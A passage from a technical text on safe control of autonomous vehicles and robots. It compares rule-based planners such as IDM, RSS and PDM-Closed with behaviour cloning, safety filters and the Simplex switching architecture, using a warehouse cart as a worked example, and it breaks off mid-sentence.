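The cart needs more room when an obstacle is moving towards it. A person walking towards the cart at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4(ρ + v/b) metres while it is stopping. The engineers have to add this distance to the sum if they want the cart to be standing still before the person reaches it.

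| Floor | Obstacle | Highest safe speed if the cart sees 2.5 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | standing still | 2.00 m/s |
| Wet | standing still | 1.46 m/s |
| Dry | person approaching at 1.4 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| Wet | person approaching at 1.4 m/s | 0.59 m/s |

Both worst cases are plausible, but allowing for both reduces the cart's speed by 70%. Engineers who write rules for real vehicles face the same choice, and the four designs below handle it in different ways.

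### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is a formula for following the vehicle in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published it in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Engineers have since used it as a simple driving policy. It sets the acceleration to

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d*/d)²],

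where v₀ is the speed the driver would like to go, a is the greatest acceleration, d is the gap, and δ, usually 4, controls how gently the car approaches v₀. The desired gap d* is

d* = d₀ + Tv + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

The desired gap d* consists of a minimum spacing d₀, a time headway T multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows with Δv, the speed at which the car is closing in on the one ahead. The parameter b is the braking the driver finds comfortable. On an empty road, the last term in the square brackets vanishes and the car settles at v₀. When the gap is small compared with d*, that term dominates and the car brakes.

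Treiber and colleagues argue that the closing-speed term makes the model collision-free. A car approaching a standing obstacle at speed v and distance d needs a steady deceleration of n = v²/(2d) to stop in time. At high speed, the model brakes at roughly n²/b, where b is the comfortable deceleration. The car therefore brakes less than it needs to when n is below b, which raises n, and more than it needs to when n is above b, which lowers n, so the braking settles near b. This argument explains the model's behavior well, but it leaves out the terms that matter at low speed.

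Two decades later, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) gave a proper proof, in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, that the gap stays above a positive minimum for as long as the equations have a solution. The proof assumes that the gap starts out positive, the leader never reverses, and the leader's acceleration and braking are bounded.

The condition "for as long as the equations have a solution" matters because the solution can break down. If the follower is standing still and is closer to the leader than d₀, the formula makes it reverse to restore the gap. In one of Albeaik and colleagues' examples, with a gap of 1 m and a d₀ of 2 m, the follower reverses faster and faster until its speed becomes infinite after about 1.06 seconds. Such starting positions arise in traffic simulations when a car changes lane or joins from a ramp. Programmers usually cut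 off the impossible values, but the simulated car then no longer follows the model that the proofs cover. Albeaik and colleagues propose several repaired versions and prove that their equations are well behaved. The simplest never lets the car reverse, but after a close start it makes the car wait too long before driving off.

The formula's more serious problem as a safe baseline is that it includes no reaction time and no limit on braking. With the parameter values commonly suggested for motorways, if one car is a metre behind another and both are travelling at 120 km/h, the follower's prescribed braking is more than 2,000 m/s², over two hundred times the acceleration of gravity. The theorem holds for a car that can brake this hard, so engineers who want a guarantee for a real car have to include the limits of its brakes, as the cart's braking rule does.

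### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driving-systems company Mobileye, included those limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

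For the rule about hitting cars from behind, let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_max during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car still covers while stopping. If the obstacle stands still and the rear vehicle is already at top speed, the formula reduces to the cart's braking rule.

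The proof is again an induction. As long as the gap is at least d_min, the cars are not touching. When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may keep accelerating for at most ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. d_min is defined so that the cars cannot collide during this response. If the rear car has stopped, it must not move again until the gap is safe. Either way, the cars return to a safe situation and the same argument applies again.

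Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds like this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max, and that the rear car's reaction time and brakes are as good as assumed. They also show that it is impossible to guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by other vehicles cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

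The choice of parameters trades safety against traffic flow. With an infinite b_max, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it stood still, and traffic moves very slowly. With a low b_max, traffic flows better, but the car ahead is more likely to brake harder than the rule assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect from one another.

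A published formula is easy for others to check, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a mistake in this one. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, they noticed that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car can brake harder, it may hit the front car before they stop, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof had assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Suppose the cart, at 2 m/s, comes up behind a heavy trolley that is moving at 1 m/s and cannot brake at more than 0.25 m/s². The cart needs 2.5 m to stop and the trolley needs 2 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of 0.5 m. But the cart would gain about 1.0 m on the trolley before their speeds became equal, so it hits the trolley. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

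Computers can do some of this checking. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) noted that the RSS rules were not stated in a formal logic, so nobody could systematically derive their consequences. The paper supplied a logic of obligation and permission in which a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translated the part of RSS about following another car into the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proved the resulting model collision-free. The proof carries over to the Python code that the paper's tools generate from the model, and monitors derived from the model check whether a simulated car behaves as the model assumes.

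### PDM-Closed

PDM-Closed drives a simulated car by trying out several simple plans and choosing the best. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded real driving. People chose its parameters, and no part of it is trained.

The program first searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination, and takes their centre line as its path. It then predicts where other vehicles and pedestrians will be by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. Next it runs the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along three paths: the centre line and the lines one metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals, each four seconds long. The program simulates how the car would move under each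 proposal, including the errors of its steering controller, and scores the results for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort. It carries out the proposal with the highest score, or makes an emergency stop if it predicts a collision within two seconds.

On a benchmark of 1,118 scenes with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100. The plain Intelligent Driver Model scored 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. Without the predictions, PDM-Closed scored 86. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that some of its success comes from ranking its proposals by nearly the same criteria as the benchmark uses.

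Nobody has proved that PDM-Closed avoids collisions. The evidence for its safety consists of scores from a simulator that gave it a perfect map and the exact position of everything around it. The invariance argument does not apply, because PDM-Closed plans for the most ordinary future rather than the worst one. If the car ahead suddenly brakes, all 15 proposals rest on a wrong prediction. The emergency stop is not guaranteed to prevent a collision either. At 15 m/s, two seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle leaves 30 m to stop. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 19 m, but on a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs more than 37 m.

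### Controllers with a certified region of attraction

A controller that keeps a machine upright or close to a path needs a different kind of safety proof. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine is certain to settle at its target. The standard way to find this region is with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the controller runs. If V decreases everywhere in the region where V ≤ c, the machine can't leave that region, because V would have to rise above c. The region is therefore invariant, and if it lies inside the safe set, the controller is safe from every state in it.

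In the simplest case, the cart is e metres to one side of its line and steers so that de/dt = −ke for some positive k. Then V = e² changes at a rate of −2ke², which is negative whenever the cart is off the line. A real cart also has a heading. If it is 0.9 m off the line, points away from it at 30 degrees and moves at 1.5 m/s, it will be more than a metre off in about 0.13 seconds, probably before any controller can turn it round. If the aisle allows one metre of deviation, the starting state is in the safe set but outside the controller's region of attraction.

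Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, certify safe regions of attraction for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a pavement. Its controller steers towards a point ahead on the path and slows down for bends. They first find a small ellipse of distance and heading errors within which a Lyapunov-type argument works for every curvature the path may have. They then divide the remaining states into cells, and for each cell a program computes a tube that encloses every possible motion starting there. The cell belongs to the region if the whole tube stays within a metre of the path and ends in the ellipse; otherwise, the program splits the cell and repeats the test on each part.

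The certified region depends on how sharply the path bends, so Jäger and colleagues compute a separate one for each narrow range of curvatures. The robot only needs to be in the regions for the bends just ahead, which leaves it more room than a single region valid for every bend would. They use such controllers as the fallback in a switching scheme called Simplex.

The proof applies only to motion equations in which the wheels never slip and the robot turns exactly as commanded, and only to curvatures within a range fixed in advance. Finding out how far ahead the robot has to predict under more realistic conditions required a detailed simulator and the robot itself.

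### Wrong models and faulty sensors

A proof about a braking rule holds only if the vehicle can brake as hard as the proof assumes. Koopman and colleagues list what can change a car's braking, including worn or overheated brakes, tyres, water, ice, slopes, and bends, which use up grip the car would need for braking. Some of these also affect the cart. A 5% downward ramp reduces its deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², as much as the wet floor did.

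Koopman and colleagues calculate that the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on the brakes and the road. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g and the leader at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the gap is about 40 m. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is about 695 m. A car that always kept the larger gap would be safe in more conditions, but no one would want to use it. Some events also violate any reasonable assumption, such as a boulder falling onto the road and stopping the leader abruptly, or a truck sliding backwards down an icy hill.

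The rule also needs correct measurements. If the cart's sensor reads 2.5 m when the true gap is 2.3 m, the cart is still moving at about 0.6 m/s when it reaches the shelf. The engineers can add 20 cm to every gap, but random sensor errors have no firm upper limit, and a run of bad readings is always possible. Koopman and colleagues doubt that taking more readings can make such runs rare enough, because a vehicle has to react within a fraction of a second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. The guarantee then becomes a probability that depends on whether the systems fail independently.

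### Cases nobody wrote down, and rules that conflict

PDM-Closed has no rule for changing lanes. This hardly mattered on the original benchmark. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it on rarer situations, where it scored 42%, still the best result of any planner tested. In ten scenes where a parked car blocked the lane, it usually stopped behind the car, and it got past only in the easiest scene, which had no oncoming traffic. When pedestrians stepped into the road, it did worse than the plain Intelligent Driver Model, even though that model supplies all its proposals. In one scene it satisfied its rule against collisions by swerving round the pedestrians at high speed, which few people would call safe.

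A newer benchmark gives a similar result. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,000 scenes selected for close interaction with other traffic. With the other cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, PDM-Closed scored 24.0 and the Intelligent Driver Model itself 15.1. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, they scored 63.7 and 55.2. A car gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so the low scores don't show how often PDM-Closed crashed. Distelzweig and colleagues describe PDM-Closed as overly conservative. A baseline that gets stuck waiting behind an obstacle is much better than one that hits it, so a score that gives both zero is of limited use for judging baselines.

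Rules can also contradict each other. RSS avoids this because each nearby vehicle only puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would easily fail if a car also had to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The cart would have the same problem if one rule told it to stand still whenever a person is within a metre and another told it to clear the fire door when the alarm sounds, since during a fire there will be people within a metre of the door. The designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority and redo the proof for that order, because the invariance argument needs at least one permitted action in every state.

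### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these rules end by stopping the machine, which works if it is safe to stop there. A cart stopped in a fire door blocks the way out, and a car stopped on a motorway may get hit from behind. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn of the "freezing robot" problem, in which a vehicle joining a motorway is so cautious that it never finds an acceptable gap. They count running out of road before merging as a safety cost, alongside collisions. Jin and colleagues mention that a fallback can also leave a robot stuck in one place so that it never completes its task.

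A helicopter can't park in the air, so its resting state has to be a hover, which needs a working controller and enough fuel. Engineers can still use the invariance argument, with the hover's region of attraction in place of the parked state, but they also need a second rule that lands the helicopter before the fuel runs out.

### Hazards that resist a formula

Some hazards are hard to define. The law requires drivers to take "reasonable care", and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "reasonable" depends on social norms that change over time. RSS formalises one interpretation. In the warehouse, the manager may want the cart not to frighten people. The engineers can turn this into a top speed and a minimum distance. But even if they prove that the cart respects both limits, it is still frightening when it follows someone down an aisle at exactly the minimum distance.

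Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that rule-based safety checks rely heavily on expert knowledge and generally achieve safety at the expense of performance. They add that hand-designed safety certificates usually take a lot of trial and error in complex tasks. These criticisms seem fair for dense traffic, but they matter less for a slow cart that may stop almost anywhere, because one page of algebra covers the main hazard.

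### What defenders of rules reply

Defenders accept that rules fail, but argue that people can at least find out why. When the cart hits the shelf on the wet floor, the engineers can measure the braking, compare it with the figure in the rule, and correct the figure. A neural network that made the same mistake would have no single number to correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider such explanations a requirement, because if an autonomous car kills someone, people will want to know why. The mistake in their own formula supports the point, since Koopman and colleagues could find it by analysis and simulation, without waiting for a crash. PDM-Closed's choices are harder to explain because they depend on how a weighted score ranks 15 proposals, but an engineer can still print out and inspect all 15.

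Verification is the stronger argument for rules when accidents are very rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving alone would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. With rules, engineers only have to recheck the safety proof after a change. Perception still has to be tested on driving data, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect to need around 100,000 hours of recorded driving to validate the sensors.

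Rules can also be improved gradually. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat roads at 54 to 56 mph or hills with patches of ice. Each region has its own limits on braking and friction, and the engineers prove a safe gap for each. A new vehicle could start with a few broad regions and drive very cautiously in them, perhaps below 20 km/h. The engineers could add faster regions as they prove safe gaps for them. Outside all the regions, the vehicle follows a defensive rule, which in most cases brings it to a stop.

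The uncertainty is then whether the vehicle has picked the right region. Koopman and colleagues propose basing the choice on evidence about the surroundings, so that a car slows down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it has detected no ice. Separate regions help only if the vehicle can tell them apart. With one rule for dry floors and another for wet ones, the cart could go back to 2 m/s in most of the warehouse. But it would have to slow to 1.46 m/s before reaching a puddle, so its sensors or map would have to show the puddle at least 1.4 m ahead. If its sensors can't detect water and nobody marks wet floors on its map, it has to use the wet rule everywhere.

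## Choosing between a clone and rules, and combining them

Human drivers slow down on a wet floor without a braking formula. A clone may learn to do the same if the cart's sensors register whatever the drivers react to, but nobody can prove that it has. Engineers can prove that a rule-based policy slows the cart on a wet floor, but they first have to find a way to detect the water.

| | Clone | Rule module |
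|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Records of safe behaviour in the conditions the machine will meet | A measurable definition of the hazard, a model of the machine and worst-case limits |
| Guarantee | Statistical: accidents are probably rarer than some rate | Conditional: no violation while the model and measurements hold |
| In unfamiliar states | Produces an action anyway, usually without warning | Still works if the model holds; otherwise may get stuck or act wrongly |
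| Cost of building | Collecting and screening logs, then supervised tests | Engineers' time for the model, the rule and the proof |
| Cost of changing | New logs, new training and new tests | Often one number, then a fresh check of the proof |
| Inspection | Mostly by watching it run | By reading it |
| Usual source of lost performance | The demonstrators' habits and errors in copying them | Margins for the worst case, and situations without a rule |

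The two guarantees cover different accidents. A long run of test shifts without an accident limits how high a clone's accident rate from all causes can plausibly be, as long as later shifts resemble the tests. The braking rule prevents every collision with a stationary object ahead, as long as the brakes and sensors work as the engineers assumed, but it doesn't prevent boxes from falling off the back. It is therefore worth test-driving a rule module too, because the tests can reveal hazards that nobody wrote a rule for.

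### Comparisons in driving simulators

*Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) lists three learned planners that scored 82 to 86 out of 100 in nuPlan's driving simulations for matching a human driver's recorded route, but only 50 to 54 for driving among cars that reacted to them. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 42 for matching the human and 92 for driving among reactive cars. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) attributes the learned planners' poor driving to situations missing from their training data, where errors compound.

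The simulated traffic favours rules, though. The reactive cars in nuPlan follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this may give an unfair advantage to a planner built on the same model. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced these cars with ones controlled by a neural network trained on recorded traffic. They report that the new benchmark better shows the strengths of learned planners in complex scenes.

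*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) concludes that rule-based planners struggle in rare, difficult situations, but in its results an older learned planner declined more than a simple rule-based one. The learned planner's score fell from 68 in random scenes to 52 in hard ones, while the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model's fell from 72 to 62. Better rules can also help. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes part of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed's weakness to its fixed design and reports much better results from a rule-based planner that can replan as it drives. It also notes that planners trained purely by imitation often respect safety constraints poorly when they drive.

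These results make a good rule-based planner the safer default for simulated traffic. This may not hold on real roads. Dauner and colleagues point out that learned planners have already driven real cars, while deploying rule-based ones remains a significant challenge.

Engineers can also divide the work between rules and learning. *Geometric Distributional Control* (Wu, 2026) does this in the traffic simulator SUMO. Explicit rules determine which actions the car may take, and a model trained on simulated drives favours the permitted actions that bring the car closer to its destination. The training drives came from a deliberately weak driver that accelerated, braked and changed lanes partly at random. Even so, Wu reports that the approach outperformed both methods that used only the known rules and other learning methods.

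### Safe-Support Q-Learning

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) make the closest direct comparison for reinforcement learning. They build one baseline by hand and another from data, then train the same kind of learner with each. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state, and their version adds a penalty that keeps the learner close to the baseline.

FrozenLake, one of the two standard test problems, is a grid of 16 squares in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The hand-crafted baseline gives zero probability to moves that lead into holes and favours the best routes. The dataset-based baseline is a clone trained only on trajectories that avoided the holes.

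The task in CartPole is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, earning one point per step. The episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues count anything beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. Their hand-crafted baseline starts from a PID controller, a classical controller that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They train a neural network to imitate this controller and add randomness so that the learner trains on varied actions. The dataset-based baseline learns from safe trajectories that the same controller produced.

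With continuous actions, each baseline comes in two forms. One adds random noise of a fixed size to the network's action, and the other adds noise whose size the network sets for each state.

| Actions | Baseline | Source of randomness | FrozenLake | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Hand-crafted | Occasional random safe action | Learner beats the baseline | Optimal performance |
| Discrete | Dataset | Occasional random safe action | Learner beats the baseline | Optimal performance |
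| Continuous | Hand-crafted | Fixed noise | not applicable | Stable, smooth learning |
| Continuous | Hand-crafted | Learned spread | not applicable | Stable, smooth learning |
| Continuous | Dataset | Fixed noise | not applicable | Low return, too cautious |
| Continuous | Dataset | Learned spread | not applicable | Low return, too cautious |

On FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning with the same baseline. In CartPole with discrete actions, most of the competing methods failed or were unstable. The method's weak results came from the most restricted setting, which had continuous actions and only recorded data. Lim and colleagues attribute them to an imperfect estimate of the baseline. Some competing methods did better there by extrapolating beyond the recorded data, which this method is designed to avoid.

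Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset-based policy, like other clones, does not strictly guarantee safety when it runs, so they use it only to constrain the learner during training and never to collect new experience. They also call the assumption that a baseline stays inside the safe set "primarily conceptual" and in practice allow a small probability of unsafe states.

These experiments are weak evidence on whether rules or clones are safer. In CartPole, both baselines are networks that imitate the same controller. The hand-crafted one can collect new data during training, while the dataset-based one has only old recordings, so its poor results may be due more to the lack of new data than to cloning. Both problems are also unusually easy to write rules for, since a person can list every dangerous move on 16 squares and a textbook controller can balance the pole. Neither problem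 includes faulty sensors or people who get in the way.

### Cloning a trusted controller

A controller that already works can still be worth cloning. A reinforcement learner often needs a neural network as its starting point, and a network may run faster than a slow planner. DAgger is also easy to run when the expert is a program, at least in a simulator.

The proof of invariance for a controller doesn't carry over to its clone, because the clone's actions may differ from the controller's. Suppose a clone of the cart's braking rule brakes a tenth of a second late. At 2 m/s, the cart travels 20 cm of its required stopping distance before it starts braking, and it hits the shelf at about 0.6 m/s. A clone that matches the rule almost perfectly on average can still make this mistake, since braking late affects only a few steps.

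Testing the clone gives only a statistical guarantee. To get the proof back, the engineers can keep the original rule running and let it override the network. They can also restrict the clone to a simple form, such as a linear formula, and have a program verify it over the states where the machine will use it.

### Putting a filter around a clone

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, let a clone do the task and use a model-based planner to keep it from hitting anything. The clone proposes a sequence of actions, of which the robot will carry out only the first part before planning again. While the robot executes its current actions, the filter checks the next ones:

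1. It calculates a region that contains every point the robot could occupy while carrying out these actions, including between time steps, and checks that no obstacle overlaps it.
2. It looks for a safe stopping manoeuvre from the state in which these actions will leave the robot.
3. If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the actions and stores the new stopping manoeuvre. Otherwise it carries out the stopping manoeuvre it stored last time.

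The robot therefore always has a safe way to stop, so the filter's invariance guarantee holds whatever action the clone proposes. The guarantee depends on the model, accurate obstacle positions and correct predictions of the robot's next state. It also depends partly on data, since Jung and colleagues take the joint acceleration limits from the demonstrations and add a small margin.

The filter's tests used two simulated mazes and a robot arm that had to pick up a can among clutter and put it in a bin. In the table, "collisions" is the share of steps with a collision, and "safe success" is the share of runs that reached the goal without breaking any safety condition.

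| Task | Policy | Collisions | Success | Safe success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Clone | 5.2% | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Medium maze | Backup planner | 0% | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| Medium maze | Clone with filter | 0% | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| Large maze | Clone | 5.7% | 100% | 15% | 470 |
| Large maze | Backup planner | 0% | 49% | 49% | 921 |
| Large maze | Clone with filter | 0% | 95% | 95% | 532 |
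| Can | Diffusion clone | 27.2% | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Can | Diffusion clone with filter | 0% | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Can | ACT clone | 35.4% | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Can | ACT clone with filter | 0% | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The maze results are the best argument for combining the two approaches. The backup planner never collides but often fails to reach the goal, while the clone reaches the goal but hits walls. Together they nearly always reach the goal without a collision. The size of the improvement is partly artificial, because the maze data included collisions and Jung and colleagues deliberately added a safety requirement the clone had not learned.

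In the can task, the filter eliminated collisions. With the filter, the diffusion clone completed more runs safely, though it took almost twice as long, but the other clone, an action-chunking network called ACT, completed fewer. Shorter chunks seemed to work better. Averaged over eight versions of each clone, the filter raised the diffusion clone's safe success rate by 9 percentage points when the clone carried out 8 actions at a time, but by only 2 with 16. It raised ACT's rate by 2 points with 8 actions and lowered it by 7 with 16.

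Jung and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm moving objects around wine glasses. Planning took about 0.42 seconds, and they assumed all obstacles stood still. At full speed the cart would travel 84 cm in that time. A version for the cart would have to allow for people moving while it plans, so it could accept fewer plans.

### Building the safety layer into training

A filter can push a clone into states that its demonstrators never visited. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) therefore keeps the filter on during training, so that the imitator can learn to handle the filter's corrections.

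The filter, called a safety layer, divides the possible accelerations into boxes. For a sample action in each box, a program checks whether an emergency stop or evasive manoeuvre after that action would avoid every place the other vehicles could reach. It then extends the result to nearby actions. For example, if the sample action leaves at least 2 m of clearance, and changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² reduces the clearance by at most 4 m, every action within 0.5 m/s² of it is safe too. The layer leaves actions in safe boxes unchanged and moves the others into the nearest safe box. If no box is safe, the car carries out the last fallback manoeuvre it stored.

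The training method is adversarial imitation. One network learns to distinguish the imitator's trajectories from the human's, and the imitator learns to produce trajectories that this network classifies as human. Unlike behaviour cloning, this requires running the imitator during training, usually in a simulator.

Geiger and Straehle prove that training with the layer can make a large difference to imitation. Let ε measure how much the imitator and the demonstrator differ in how often they visit each state and take each action, and let c be the largest cost of one step. If the imitator trains with the layer, its total cost over T steps differs from the demonstrator's by at most

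2εTc.

If the engineers add the layer only afterwards, the difference can grow with T². In one example, an imitator occasionally gets too close to the car ahead but has learned to drop back. A layer added later pushes it onto a strip at the side of the road instead. The imitator has never been there and hasn't learned to return, so it stays on the strip for the rest of the episode.

The experiment used about 1,500 recorded car trajectories from a German motorway. Ordinary adversarial imitation crashed or left the road in 11% or 13% of runs, depending on the type of policy. Penalising collisions during training still gave rates of 11% and 22%. No version with the safety layer crashed, but they imitated the human drivers less accurately, with the average distance from the human's path rising from 0.44–0.53 to 0.57–0.60. Adding the layer only after training gave distances of 0.59 and 0.60, so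 training with it made little difference here, despite the theorem.

The remaining guarantee depends on a model, as it does with rules. The car stays safe for the whole episode if it has a safe action at the start and the other vehicles stay within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The experiment excluded vehicles once they were behind the car, so the guarantee does not cover being hit from behind. The other cars also followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car. Geiger and Straehle add that their method of dividing actions into boxes is practical only when there are few action dimensions, and that planning for the worst case can make a car too cautious.

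### Extracting rules from an expert's behaviour

Rules can also be learned from the logs. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Müller, Böcking and Färber fit a decision tree that predicts the expert's action from the state. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if the gap is below 2.6 m and the speed is above 1.8 m/s, brake". They keep a rule only if it applies to a large enough share of the recorded states (its support) and the expert took the rule's action in a large enough share of those states (its confidence). The remaining rules then override a learner whenever it chooses a different action.

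Müller and colleagues tested the rules on a novice that otherwise chose its actions at random. In CartPole, the novice scored between 8 and 95 without the rules. With the complete set, it sometimes matched the expert and dropped to about 167 at worst. The rules also helped in a simulated moon landing, though results varied widely. They did not help in a two-legged walking task, which the expert often failed.

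The moon-landing task shows that safety rules extracted from an expert can include its risky habits. The expert tried to reach the landing pad even from far away. The rules forced the novice to attempt the same manoeuvres, which it sometimes couldn't complete without crashing, when it would have been better to land safely elsewhere.

The support threshold can also remove rules for rare situations, however important they are. Müller and colleagues set it at 0.5% of 15,000 recorded steps, or 75 steps, so a rule for an emergency that took up only 50 steps would be lost. They suggest collecting demonstrations specifically of critical situations, which would make such rules easier to keep.

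They state that the rules are guaranteed to avoid wrong decisions only if the demonstrations cover every critical state, which only the expert can check. In most applications, this leaves no safety guarantee. The rules are still useful as a draft. Engineers can read them, remove the risky ones, and try to prove that the rest keep the machine inside a safe set.

### Choosing for a particular machine

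A reasonable procedure starts with the hazards and uses cloning where rules run out:

1. List the ways the machine can do harm, and mark those that its sensors can detect early enough to prevent.
2. Write rules for the marked hazards, choose a safe resting state, and calculate how much the worst-case assumptions slow the machine down.
3. If the rules do the job well enough, use them alone.
4. Otherwise, clone an expert for the rest of the task and put the rules around the clone as a filter.
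5. For each harm without a rule, decide what accident rate is acceptable and how many supervised trials it would take to support it.

The cart's main hazard is touching something while moving, and its sensors can measure the distance to nearby objects, so the engineers should start with the braking rule. If the cart then spends too long waiting behind abandoned pallets, they can train a clone of human drivers to steer around them. The filter has to check the whole area the cart will sweep, because the back of a turning cart can hit a shelf even when the way ahead is clear. It should also run at every step, so the clone can't commit the cart to a long chunk of actions.

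With this arrangement, a steering mistake usually leads to a stop instead of a collision. When the floor is wet, the engineers change the braking figure without retraining the clone, though they should expect the filter to interrupt the clone more often. The filtered clone is a good starting point for a learner, but the braking rule should remain the fallback.

For a robot that helps hospital patients sit up in bed, engineers can limit force and speed, but they can't write down when a movement will hurt. A push that is harmless for one patient may be painful for another with a broken rib. Experienced nurses adjust to a patient's face and breathing, often without being able to explain how. A policy cloned from the nurses therefore has to choose the robot's movements within the force and speed limits, and the robot's sensors have to pick up the signs the nurses use.

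Stopping halfway isn't necessarily safe either, so the robot needs a position in which it can support the patient until a nurse takes over. The hospital would need about 3,000 supervised lifts without an injury to be 95% confident that the robot injures fewer than one patient in 1,000, and it would have to restart the count after retraining the clone. A nurse should stay at the bedside until the count is complete.

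## Switching between the learner and the baseline

A learner can drive the cart with the braking rule as a fallback. A third program, called the monitor, decides at every step which of the two has control. It must intervene early enough to prevent a collision, but late enough that the learner can try actions the baseline wouldn't have taken.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement of learner, monitor and baseline the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Each control period goes like this:

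1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state in which that action would leave the machine.
3. If the baseline could keep the machine safe from the predicted state, the machine carries out the learner's action.
4. If not, the baseline takes over immediately, from the current state.
5. While the baseline has control, the monitor checks whether the machine is well inside its normal range again, and returns control to the learner when it is.

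None of these steps depends on how the learner works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the baseline's proof. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using Simplex to protect vehicles and drones at runtime when they use large pretrained models, whose behaviour nobody can specify completely.

The monitor has to test the predicted state because testing the current one can be a step too late. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s, 2.6 m from a shelf, and needs 2.5 m to stop. The learner proposes continuing for another tenth of a second, which would reduce the gap to 2.4 m. The monitor rejects this, and the baseline stops the cart 10 cm from the shelf. A monitor that checked only the current gap would have approved the action, and the baseline would then have taken over at 2.4 m and hit the shelf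 at about 0.45 m/s.

Some designs blend the two controllers' actions instead of switching between them, which makes the motion smoother. Jäger and colleagues point out that the blended actions can cancel out, as when one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, and that the combined behaviour is hard to prove safe.

### The state at handover

The central condition of Simplex is that the baseline must be safe from the state in which it receives control, not only from its own starting states.

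Let B be the set of states from which the baseline stays safe for as long as it runs, and let F(s, a) again be all the states that could follow action a in state s. The monitor allows the learner's action only if

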